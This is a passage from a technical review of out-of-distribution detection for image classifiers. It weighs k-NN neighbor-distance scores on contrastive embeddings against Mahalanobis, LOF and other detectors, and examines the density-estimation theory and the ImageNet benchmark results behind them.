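- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** looks for points that lie unusually far out along directions in which the training data vary little.
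- **A one-class support vector machine (SVM)** learns a boundary around the training data.
- **An isolation forest** splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers.
- **LODA** combines many simple histograms, each built from a random one-dimensional view of the data.

Bukhsh and Saeed ran the same five on a classifier of vocal sounds trained without a contrastive loss. The table gives both sets of results, averaged over several OOD datasets.

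| Detector | Images, FPR95 | Images, AUROC | Sounds, FPR95 | Sounds, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 11.1 | 97.9 | 43.9 | 92.4 |
| LOF | 40.1 | 93.5 | 70.7 | 85.2 |
| PCA | 37.3 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 51.9 |
| One-class SVM | 52.3 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| Isolation forest | 65.5 | 77.0 | 97.2 | 52.1 |
| LODA | 76.4 | 62.6 | 97.8 | 32.7 |

The k-NN score is well ahead in both experiments, so its lead over these methods doesn't depend on contrastive training. Some of the competitors may have had poor settings, though. The one-class SVM for images measured similarity as exp(−d²/512), where d is the distance between two embeddings. Normalized embeddings are never more than 2 apart, so if the SVM received those, every pair had a similarity between 0.992 and 1, and the SVM would have had little chance of distinguishing clusters from the space between them. LODA's AUROC of 32.7% on sounds, far worse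 than guessing, is another reason to be careful about the size of the k-NN score's lead.

The isolation forest has a more basic problem with embeddings. Each split uses one randomly chosen coordinate, so a tree built from 256 images, as here, uses only a handful of the 512 coordinates to score any one image. Gu and colleagues attribute its weakness on high-dimensional data to this. In their tests, it had the lowest failure rate of all the detectors on a large collection of mostly simpler benchmarks, but its AUROC was only 50% to 56% on four datasets with at least 500 dimensions.

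LOF is the method most closely related to k-NN, and *LUNAR* (2021) gives formulas that show how they differ. LOF defines the reachability distance from a point to a neighbor as the larger of two distances: the distance between them and the distance from the neighbor to its own k-th neighbor. A point's local density is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbors. The LOF score is the neighbors' average local density divided by the point's own. It is around 1 for an ordinary point and higher for an outlier. In the circle example with k = 2, the image at 7 degrees scores 0.9 and the one at 50 degrees scores 5.2.

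This adjustment helps when some classes are more spread out than others. A distance of 0.2 might be normal in a loose cluster but unusual near a tight one, and k-NN applies the same threshold to both. SupCon tends to make all classes compact, which leaves less for LOF to correct. This compactness may even make LOF less reliable, because when the training images of a class are very close together, an ordinary new image just outside the cluster can get a very high ratio. That would fit LOF's fairly good AUROC but poor FPR95 on images.

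LOF has done better elsewhere. On three of the high-dimensional datasets that Gu and colleagues tested, it beat the average neighbor distance by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, compared LOF with Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-101 trained as an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the AUROC was 90.5% for Mahalanobis distance, 92.4% for LOF and 93.2% for a version of LOF that uses cosine distance within the predicted class. They combined several layers of the network, weighted using OOD examples, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the k-NN score.

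Szyc and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the training data followed Gaussians. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class, Mahalanobis distance fell to an AUROC of about 50%, while LOF stayed above 80%. A Gaussian score can therefore fail even when its assumption is correct, because there are too few points to estimate the covariance matrix. The matrix is easier to estimate for the CIFAR-10 networks, which have 5,000 images per class and 512 dimensions.

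On those embeddings, the Gaussian score had an FPR95 of 16.5%, better than all five older detectors. Sun and colleagues classify those five as non-parametric, meaning they make no assumptions about the data's distribution. Avoiding such assumptions is not enough to make a good detector, so k-NN's success needs a more specific explanation.

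## Whether the case for distribution-free distances holds

Sun and colleagues argue that the k-NN score works well because it assumes nothing about how the embeddings are distributed. Their evidence is that the embeddings they tested do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They also argue theoretically that the distance to the k-th neighbor estimates the density of the training data, so thresholding that distance is optimal if novel inputs are equally likely to land anywhere the training data are sparse.

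"Distribution-free" here means the detector doesn't assume a particular family of distributions, such as Gaussians. Statisticians also use the term for a guarantee that a method's stated error rate holds whatever the distribution. Any score, including the k-NN score, can have that guarantee.

### A false-alarm rate that holds for any distribution

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a general method for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate. Alkhatib and Tay (2026), in *Contrastive Conformal Sets*, apply it to contrastive embeddings. A novelty detector first scores n ID images held out from training. To reject at most a share α of future ID images, it sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. With 1,000 held-out images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

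The proof only requires that the new ID image and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score then has the same chance of taking each of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the highest 50 places, so the false-alarm rate is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This is an average over possible held-out sets, and the rate for any one set of 1,000 images is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

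The guarantee that the detector rejects 5% of ID images holds however it computes its scores. A detector that gave every image a random score would also reject 5% of ID images, and it would accept about 95% of novel ones. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer neighbor distances to a Gaussian.

The guarantee also does not apply to each class separately. When Müller and Hein set a Gaussian score to reject 5% of ImageNet test images, 366 of the 1,000 classes had no rejected images. Chance alone would have left out about 100, so some classes produced far more than their share of the false alarms.

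Setting the threshold on training embeddings invalidates the proof, because training images are not exchangeable with new ones. The contrastive loss pulled the training images together and was never applied to new ones. A Gaussian score also has a problem because its mean and covariance are fitted to the same training images. This effect can be large even with ideal data. Suppose 50,000 training embeddings of 2,048 numbers each follow a Gaussian exactly. The covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, and fitting them partly captures sampling noise. A threshold that rejects 5% of the training embeddings would then reject about 40% of new ones from the same Gaussian. With 512 numbers per embedding, it would reject about 7%.

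Sehwag and colleagues avoid both problems by setting SSD's threshold on a separate calibration set. For k-NN, leaving each training image out of its own neighbor search removes most of the second problem, but the encoder was still trained on those images. Neither problem affects the AUROC and FPR95 comparisons between scores, which use ID test images.

### Failing a normality test

Sun and colleagues used the standard Henze–Zirkler test to check whether the embeddings of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The test rejected normality at the 5% significance level.

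The finding that the embeddings are not Gaussian is believable but unsurprising. The penultimate embeddings of a standard ResNet contain no negative numbers, while a Gaussian always has some chance of producing them. Normalized embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, so they cannot follow a Gaussian that varies in every direction. With thousands of images per class, a test can also detect departures from a Gaussian that are too small to matter.

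More importantly, a detector can rank inputs well even when it assumes the wrong distribution. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the training data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With enough data, a normality test would reject the Gaussian, yet distance from the mean would perfectly separate the training data from any novel value outside that range. If the training data instead formed two tight groups at −1 and 1, the test would also reject the Gaussian, but a novel value at 0 would be at the mean and look perfectly typical. Rejecting normality therefore doesn't show whether distance from the mean will separate novel inputs from the training data.

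A Gaussian model can rank points in exactly the right order, from most to least typical, even when the data are not Gaussian. For example, the density may fall steadily with Mahalanobis distance but more slowly than in a Gaussian. Extreme values are then more common than the model implies, so its estimated probabilities are wrong, but the ranking is still correct.

SSD is a practical example, since a single Gaussian is a poor description of ten classes of object, yet it detected novel images well.

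### Subtracting a background distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a weakness in the Gaussian score that is unrelated to whether the features are normally distributed. They used the common version for labeled data, which gives each class its own mean, shares one covariance matrix across classes, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest class. The squared distance sums contributions from hundreds of directions, many of which may contain no information about novelty.

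For example, one direction might contribute 1 to the distance for an ID image and 9 for a novel one, while another 500 directions together contribute about 500 for each image, with a standard deviation of 32. The difference of 8 is small compared with that variation, so the total distance is larger for the novel image in only about 57% of pairs.

Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

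RMD = d²(class) − d²(all),

where d²(all) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without labels. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and the distances cancel. In directions where the class means differ, the single Gaussian is wider, so it subtracts less and leaves most of the signal in place.

Ren and colleagues simulated this with data that were exactly Gaussian within each class and had only one informative direction. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.1%, while relative Mahalanobis distance reached 100%. Mahalanobis distance can therefore do badly even when its distributional assumption is true.

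The results on images show where the correction helps. ViT, a vision transformer, processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP is an encoder trained to match images with their captions. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Network | Training data | Novel data | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
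| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 91.2 |
| ViT, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 |

The gain disappears once the ViT has been fine-tuned on the in-distribution classes. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes the uninformative directions, which would leave nothing for the background distance to cancel.

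They also replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a trained density model that can fit many other shapes. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of the plain density score from 74.9% to 76.1%. Keeping the Gaussians and subtracting the background raised it to 81.0%, and doing both raised it to 78.3%. In this experiment, relaxing the Gaussian assumption helped much less than changing what the score measured. The experiment covered one pair of datasets and used a simple one-layer flow, so a better density model might have gained more.

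### Normalizing before fitting

Some departures from normality do make the Gaussian score less effective at detecting novelty. Müller and Hein studied why the score works well on some ImageNet classifiers and poorly on others that are equally accurate. In a SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, embedding lengths varied much more than the fitted Gaussians implied, both between classes and within them. Longer embeddings tended to get larger Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or novel, so the detector accepted many novel images with short embeddings. Plain black or single-color images often passed because they produce little activity in the network and so have short embeddings.

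Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means and the shared covariance matrix, and does the same to each test embedding. The table shows how it changed the results for three transformers. "Mismatch" measures how much the variances of individual classes differ from the shared ones, and is zero when they all agree. FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted, averaged over five datasets.

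| Network | Mismatch, raw | Mismatch, normalized | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Normalization helped most on networks whose embeddings the Gaussian fitted worst. It lowered FPR95 on 41 of the 44 networks tested, and the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with augreg, a mix of image augmentation and regularization, and their embeddings were already close to Gaussian.

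A bad Gaussian fit can cause bad detection, as Sun and colleagues suspected. But Mahalanobis++ fixes much of the problem while keeping the Gaussian model. It puts all the embeddings on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but it improves the fit along individual directions, which is closer to what the score uses.

### Whether the original comparison was fair

Normalization could account for part of k-NN's 8.8-point lead over the Mahalanobis detector on the cross-entropy network in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their k-NN score always uses normalized embeddings, while the Mahalanobis detector, an older Gaussian score, conventionally uses raw ones. On the SupCon network, they compared k-NN with SSD+, a Gaussian score that also normalizes embeddings in Sehwag and colleagues' published algorithm. Sun and colleagues don't specify whether they normalized the embeddings for either Gaussian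 score.

On a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon on ImageNet, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR95 of 95.5% for the raw Gaussian score, 44.5% for the normalized one and 47.0% for k-NN. Anyone who compared k-NN only with the raw score would have attributed the improvement to nearest-neighbor scoring, when it came from dividing the features by their length.

It is also unclear whether the SSD+ baseline used one Gaussian per class or one for the whole training set. One per class would hardly work on ImageNet, where each class has only about 1,300 images and the embedding has 2,048 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from one class would show no variation in more than 700 directions, and the distance formula divides by that variation. The ImageNet baseline must therefore have shared a covariance matrix between classes, used a single Gaussian, or stabilized the matrices in some way.

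k-NN's advantage on CIFAR-10 may still be real, but the experiment changed more than one thing, so it can't establish that freedom from the Gaussian assumption was the cause.

### From a neighbor distance to a density

The theoretical argument starts from a simple way to estimate density. If k of the n training embeddings lie within a distance r of a point, the region around it contains a fraction k/n of the data. Dividing by the size of the region gives the density. Normalized embeddings with m coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so for small r the size of the region is about c·r^(m−1), where c is a constant. The estimate is

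density ≈ k / (c n r^(m−1)).

Since r is the distance to the k-th neighbor, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density.

To show that the estimate approaches the true density, Sun and colleagues cite a result in which the expected error is governed by

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k).

The first term reflects the size of the region, which may be too large to represent the density at its center. The second reflects chance variation in the number of neighbors. For their CIFAR-10 setup, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.001^(1/511), or about 0.99, and the second is 0.14.

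The result leaves out a constant factor, so a term of 0.99 doesn't mean an error of 99%. But the term barely shrinks as data are added. With a hundred times as many training images and the same k, it would fall only to 0.98. Reducing it to 0.1 would require around 10^512 images. We can therefore conclude almost nothing about this detector from a result about unlimited data.

The estimates are also implausible as densities. Increasing the neighbor distance by 10% lowers the estimated density by a factor of 1.1^511, which is more than 10^21.

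### Low dimension as a defense

One reply is that the embeddings don't fill all 511 dimensions. If they lie close to a curved surface with b dimensions, the relevant exponent is roughly 1/b. Gu and colleagues include such an intrinsic dimension in their theory of neighbor methods. They assume that the share of data within distance r of an ID point is at least a·r^b for small r, where a may vary from point to point.

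With k/n still at 0.001, the first error term would become:

| Intrinsic dimension b | (k/n)^(1/b) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 511 | 0.99 |

This helps a lot if b is around five, but not if it is 50. Contrastive training with labels plausibly lowers b, since the loss draws each class toward a point. In the cross-entropy network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, however, nine directions held only about 70% of the variance, so the rest were not negligible. Neither point gives a value for b.

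A low intrinsic dimension weakens the density argument in a second way. If the ID embeddings lie exactly on a surface, any point off the surface has an ID density of zero. Two novel inputs at different distances from the surface then have the same density, but the k-NN score still ranks one as more novel. The score is still a sensible measure of how far an input is from the data, but it no longer measures density.

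The distance is much easier to estimate than the density. For a new image, the region that reaches its 50th neighbor contains about 0.1% of the ID distribution, with a typical relative error of 14% in any number of dimensions. High dimension even makes the distance more stable. If the share of data within distance r grows as r^10, a 14% error in the share corresponds to an error of only about 1.4% in r. The k-NN score therefore reliably estimates how far one must go from an image to find 0.1% of the ID data, and problems arise only when that distance is converted into a density.

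### Ranking as a defense

Another reply is that a detector only needs to rank images correctly, not estimate their density. For fixed k, n and m, the estimated density falls whenever the neighbor distance rises, so density and distance give the same ranking by familiarity. The absurd factor of 10^21 therefore doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on which image in each ID–novel pair the detector scores as more familiar.

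This is a good defense of the k-NN score, but it applies equally well to a Gaussian score. If a poor density estimate is acceptable as long as it ranks points correctly, the Henze–Zirkler result is no objection to using a Gaussian. Preferring nearest neighbors therefore requires evidence that they rank points better.

No score outperforms all others for every possible pair of ID and novel distributions. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that any change to a score that reverses or ties the order of even one pair of inputs lowers the AUROC for some distributions. Suppose the Gaussian score ranks image A as more familiar than image B, and k-NN ranks them the other way around. If all ID inputs look like A and all novel inputs look like B, the Gaussian score has an AUROC of 100% and k-NN has 0%. Swapping A and B reverses the result.

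These distributions are artificial, and k-NN could still win on most real datasets. But the theorem shows that assuming no distribution doesn't make a score better for all of them. Wang and Xiao also tried moving embeddings toward nearby training classes before scoring them. One version raised the AUROC on held-out data from the benchmark used for tuning but lowered it on the target benchmarks.

### What the optimality theorem adds

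Sun and colleagues' theorem concerns a mixture in which a fraction ε of inputs is novel. If the densities of ID and novel inputs were known, the probability that an input z is ID would be

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

The Bayes classifier, the best possible for a given balance of errors, accepts z when this probability is at least some value β. Since nothing is known about novel inputs, Sun and colleagues assume that p_out equals a constant c₀ wherever p_in is below a cutoff, and zero elsewhere. They then replace p_in with the k-NN density estimate and show that the classifier then accepts exactly the inputs whose k-th neighbor distance is below a threshold.

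In the simplest case, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.5, so half of all inputs are novel and the classifier accepts any input that is more likely than not to be ID. Where p_out is c₀, it accepts z if the estimated ID density is at least c₀. The theorem uses this same value as the cutoff for p_out, which is c₀ when the estimated density is below the cutoff and zero when it is above. The classifier therefore rejects z below the cutoff and accepts it above. Because the estimated density falls as the neighbor distance grows, this rule is equivalent to a threshold on distance.

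The equivalence is correct, but it follows from the definitions. It holds for any number of training images and any quality of density estimate, because both sides use the same estimate. Replacing the neighbor estimate with a fitted Gaussian density would give the same theorem for a Gaussian score. Any connection with the true Bayes classifier has to come from the convergence result, which guarantees almost nothing in 511 dimensions.

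The experiments also conflict with the assumption that novel images land evenly across the empty part of the sphere. If the images did, nearly all of them would be almost perpendicular to the training embeddings, at a distance of about 1.4, and detection would be almost perfect. But the SupCon network with the k-NN score accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images, so those images must have landed much closer to the training data than they would if they were spread evenly.

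Near-OOD inputs, such as wolves when the training classes include dogs, are likely to gather near the training data. A high ID density is then not enough to conclude that an input is familiar. The Bayes classifier compares the ID density with the OOD density, as in this made-up example.

| Location | ID density | Novel density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the dog cluster | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
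| Between dogs and wolves | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Ranking by ID density makes the second location look more familiar, while the ratio correctly favors the first.

Relative Mahalanobis distance is an attempt at such a ratio. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of the density under one Gaussian divided by the density under a background Gaussian. The background Gaussian represents novel inputs, which assumes that they resemble the training set as a whole. For near-OOD images, this assumption is more realistic than an even spread over the sphere, and it may partly explain why Ren and colleagues' correction helped on CIFAR-100.

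### Density depends on the representation

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density estimate can fail to identify anomalies, because densities change when data are re-expressed. Stretching a region lowers the density of its points and squeezing it raises their density, even if the change is reversible and so loses no information.

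Suppose ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. Squaring every number makes the distribution uniform. Raising every number to the fourth power instead makes values near 0 common and values near 1 rare.

| Input | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

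A density-based detector would rate 0.1 as more novel than 0.9 in the first representation and less novel in the last. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of representation can make any distribution uniform, and another can give each point any chosen density. They argue that an ideal detector with unlimited data should give the same result in every such representation, and that low density therefore can't be what makes an input anomalous.

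The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because stretching changes both by the same factor. If novel inputs are spread evenly over x, the ratio of ID to novel density at 0.1 is 0.2 in all three representations. But computing the ratio requires knowing where novel inputs fall, and an even spread in one representation is uneven in another. So anyone who assumes that novel inputs are uniform on the sphere of embeddings is making a substantive claim about the encoder.

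A defender of k-NN can reasonably answer that nobody regards all representations as equally good, and that contrastive training aims to find one in which nearby images are alike in ways that matter. This justifies using the method, but the method still relies on assumptions, which are now built into the encoder and the distance. The CIFAR-10 results fit this view, since changing the training loss mattered more than changing the score.

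In one respect, k-NN assumes more than a Gaussian does. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by ten doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, because the covariance matrix rescales to match. But it does change neighbor distances, and the first coordinate may then dominate them.

### When a gap is enough

A better theoretical case for k-NN needs neither a density estimate nor evenly spread novel inputs. If every novel embedding is at least a distance g from every ID embedding, then a novel embedding's k-th nearest neighbor in a clean training set is also at least g away. If every ID image also has at least k training neighbors closer than g, a threshold of g on the k-th neighbor distance separates the two groups perfectly.

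Gu and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for sampling error and some anomalies in the training set. Their guarantee covers in-distribution points well inside the familiar region. Points at its edge have fewer neighbors, so the detector may reject them. To illustrate this, they moved a cluster of five anomalies toward a cloud of normal points. As the gap closed, the method misclassified more of the normal points around the edge.

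The guarantee also requires the share of anomalies among the training images to be smaller than k/n. With k = 50 and n = 50,000, that share must be below 0.1%, or fewer than 50 images. Fifty nearly identical anomalies would be enough to make similar images look familiar.

Unlike a Gaussian assumption, this condition does not restrict the shape of the familiar region. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the normal points form a ring and the anomalies lie at its center. Neighbor methods detect these anomalies easily, while a single Gaussian would rate them as the most typical points. LOF does better than k-NN in another example, where some groups of normal points are more tightly packed than others.

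Contrastive training can help to meet the condition because pulling a class together brings each ID image closer to its k-th neighbor, so a smaller gap is enough. Held-out ID images can be used to measure those distances but not the size of the gap, which depends on novel images that the detector has not seen.

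## How far the gains hold on ImageNet

The gap between the training data and novel images is harder to maintain when the training data cover more kinds of objects. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred for individual breeds, and its other classes include many common foods, tools and buildings. A novel photograph is therefore much more likely to resemble something in the ImageNet-1K training set.

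### Four sets of novel images

Sun and colleagues repeated their comparison on ImageNet-1K with two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with cross-entropy and one with SupCon. Their novel images were plants from the nature-recording site iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and patterns from Textures. The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of novel images accepted.

| Training and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
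|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Cross-entropy, k-NN | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| SupCon, SSD+ | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| SupCon, k-NN | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

(The printed average for k-NN with cross-entropy seems to contain a small error, since the four rates average 54.4%.)

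Replacing the Gaussian score with k-NN lowers the average by 32.8 points on the cross-entropy network and by 24.8 on the SupCon network. Replacing cross-entropy with SupCon lowers it by 24.2 points with a Gaussian score and by 16.2 with k-NN. The score therefore matters more than the training on ImageNet, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10.

But the Gaussian baselines were weak. On three of the four datasets, the Mahalanobis score accepted more than 95% of the novel images, which is worse than guessing. Sun and colleagues say SSD+ did poorly because a Gaussian for each class is less realistic with a thousand classes. However, Müller and Hein's normalized Gaussian slightly outperformed k-NN on a SupCon ResNet-50, so a Gaussian score can work well even with that many classes.

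With cross-entropy training, k-NN's good average comes from Textures. On the other three datasets, it accepts an average of 68.9% of the novel images, compared with 66.6% for maximum softmax probability. ODIN, an older method that softens the softmax and slightly alters the image before scoring it, accepts 58.6%. With SupCon, k-NN beats the softmax baseline on every dataset, by 15 to 52 percentage points. The evidence for combining contrastive training with neighbor distances is therefore much broader than the evidence for neighbor distances alone.

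The SupCon network had other advantages. It trained for 700 passes through the data, far more than usual for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it classified ImageNet images more accurately (79.1% against 75.1%). Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gain. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared many ImageNet classifiers. The more accurate ones did better with the softmax score, but when each network was used with its best score, those trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well. The longer training could still have improved the embeddings in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

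A vision transformer did as well without a contrastive loss. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K with cross-entropy, and its average FPR95 was 38.0% with k-NN and 63.2% with Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning implies earlier training, which may explain much of the k-NN result. The transformer also accepted 39.9% of the Textures images, almost four times as many as the cross-entropy ResNet-50. The ResNet's strong result on Textures therefore depends on its embeddings, and k-NN may not reproduce it with another network.

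### Searching 1% of the training set

Each ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so storing one for every ImageNet training image takes about 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues tried keeping a random 1% of the embeddings, about 13 per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match.

| Search | SupCon, FPR95 | Cross-entropy, FPR95 | Time per image, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 38.5% | 54.7% | 10.5 ms |
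| Random 1% | 39.2% | 54.3% | 7.0 ms |

Accuracy barely changes because the full and reduced searches both estimate the distance from a test image within which about 0.08% of the training data lies, and sampling noise has little effect on this distance in high dimensions. The reduced search and the softmax score each take 7.0 milliseconds, so the search adds no measurable time, while SSD+ takes 28.3 milliseconds.

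Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list k-NN among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude. They timed batches of 200 images on a graphics card, which processes a batch quickly, so a full search can take much longer than the network itself. Sun and colleagues' per-image times include a slow pass through the network, so the search seems fast by comparison. Both results can be right, and a busy system would have more reason to use the 1% version. Zhang and colleagues also warn that storing representations of training images could expose private data to attack.

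### Training on ImageNet without labels

Sehwag and colleagues also tested SSD on ImageNet, again comparing it with a network trained with labels and scored by Mahalanobis distance. The last two columns show the few-shot version, which uses one or five examples per novel class. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Novel data | SSD | Labeled network | SSD, one example | SSD, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
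| SVHN | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 95.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 45.2 | 75.5 | 89.4 | 93.3 |

SSD does about as well as the network trained with labels on house numbers and ten points better on textures, but it does worse than chance on ImageNet-O.

ImageNet-O is difficult by design. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its creators took ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, removed the ImageNet-1K classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of 200 familiar classes. The labeled network in this comparison still does better on ImageNet-O than the detector trained without labels, even though the set consists of a labeled classifier's mistakes. One possible reason is that the creators selected images using softmax confidence, while the labeled network used a Gaussian score.

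The selection may also have favored clear photographs of a single object. An encoder trained without labels could treat those as typical of ImageNet, whatever the object is, but Sehwag and colleagues didn't test this. Using a few examples of the outliers raises the AUROC from 45.2% to 89.4%, so SSD's embeddings contain information that separates the two groups but that the ordinary Gaussian score doesn't capture.

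### Near-OOD images in OpenOOD v1.5

Neither experiment includes NINCO or SSB-hard, the near-OOD sets that Zhang and colleagues chose for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K. The benchmark's far-OOD sets for ImageNet are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

The softmax and k-NN columns below use networks trained with cross-entropy. CIDER gives each class a prototype vector, pulls images toward their class's prototype, and pushes the prototypes apart. It then scores images by neighbor distance. The figures are AUROC in percent.

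| Training data | Near, softmax | Near, k-NN | Near, CIDER | Far, softmax | Far, k-NN | Far, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 77.8 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 92.2 |

On far-OOD images, k-NN outperforms softmax by two to five points on all four training sets. On near-OOD images, it leads by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, has no advantage on CIFAR-100, and trails by 4.9 points on ImageNet-1K. Among the scores that Zhang and colleagues applied to ordinary networks, k-NN ranks first for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K.

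The deficit grows with the number of classes, but we can't tell from the table whether the number of classes is the cause. ImageNet images are also larger and more varied than CIFAR images. ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes, is tested with the same novel datasets but uses a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. The tuning may also have favored far-OOD detection, because Zhang and colleagues tuned each method for ImageNet on held-out images from OpenImage-O.

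ASH performed best on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images. It deletes most of the values in a late layer of the network and adjusts the rest before the classifier computes its logits. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, far below the softmax baseline. A method's ranking on small images is evidently a poor guide to its ranking on ImageNet, for k-NN as well as ASH.

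On ImageNet-1K, CIDER scores two points higher than k-NN on an ordinary network for far-OOD images but two points lower for near-OOD images, so its results don't suggest that contrastive training solves the near-OOD problem. However, Zhang and colleagues may not have trained CIDER for long. Where no official ImageNet network was available, they fine-tuned an existing classifier for 30 passes through the data, while Sun and colleagues trained with SupCon for 700. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training to work at this scale.

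CIDER is also a different loss from SupCon, and OpenOOD v1.5 has no results for plain SupCon embeddings. Müller and Hein tested a SupCon ResNet-50, but their average doesn't show how k-NN did on near-OOD images alone. It is therefore unclear whether SupCon's large gain on Sun and colleagues' four datasets carries over to near-OOD images, and CIDER's weak result isn't enough to rule it out.

### Familiar objects among the novel images

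Many of the "novel" images in the common ImageNet test sets contain objects from the thousand ImageNet-1K classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set for such objects.

| Novel dataset | Images containing a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

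Some of the overlap comes from the class names. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a novel class happens to show a familiar object, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

Because of contamination, a detector can be marked wrong for correctly recognizing an ImageNet class. One image labeled as novel shows a flying fox hanging in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognized the oranges and accepted the image, which counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image and was marked correct.

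Because some Places images contain familiar objects, even a perfect detector, set to accept 95% of such images and reject all others, would accept about 57% of the dataset. Sun and colleagues' SupCon network with k-NN accepted 59.2%. It may still have wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected many images, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

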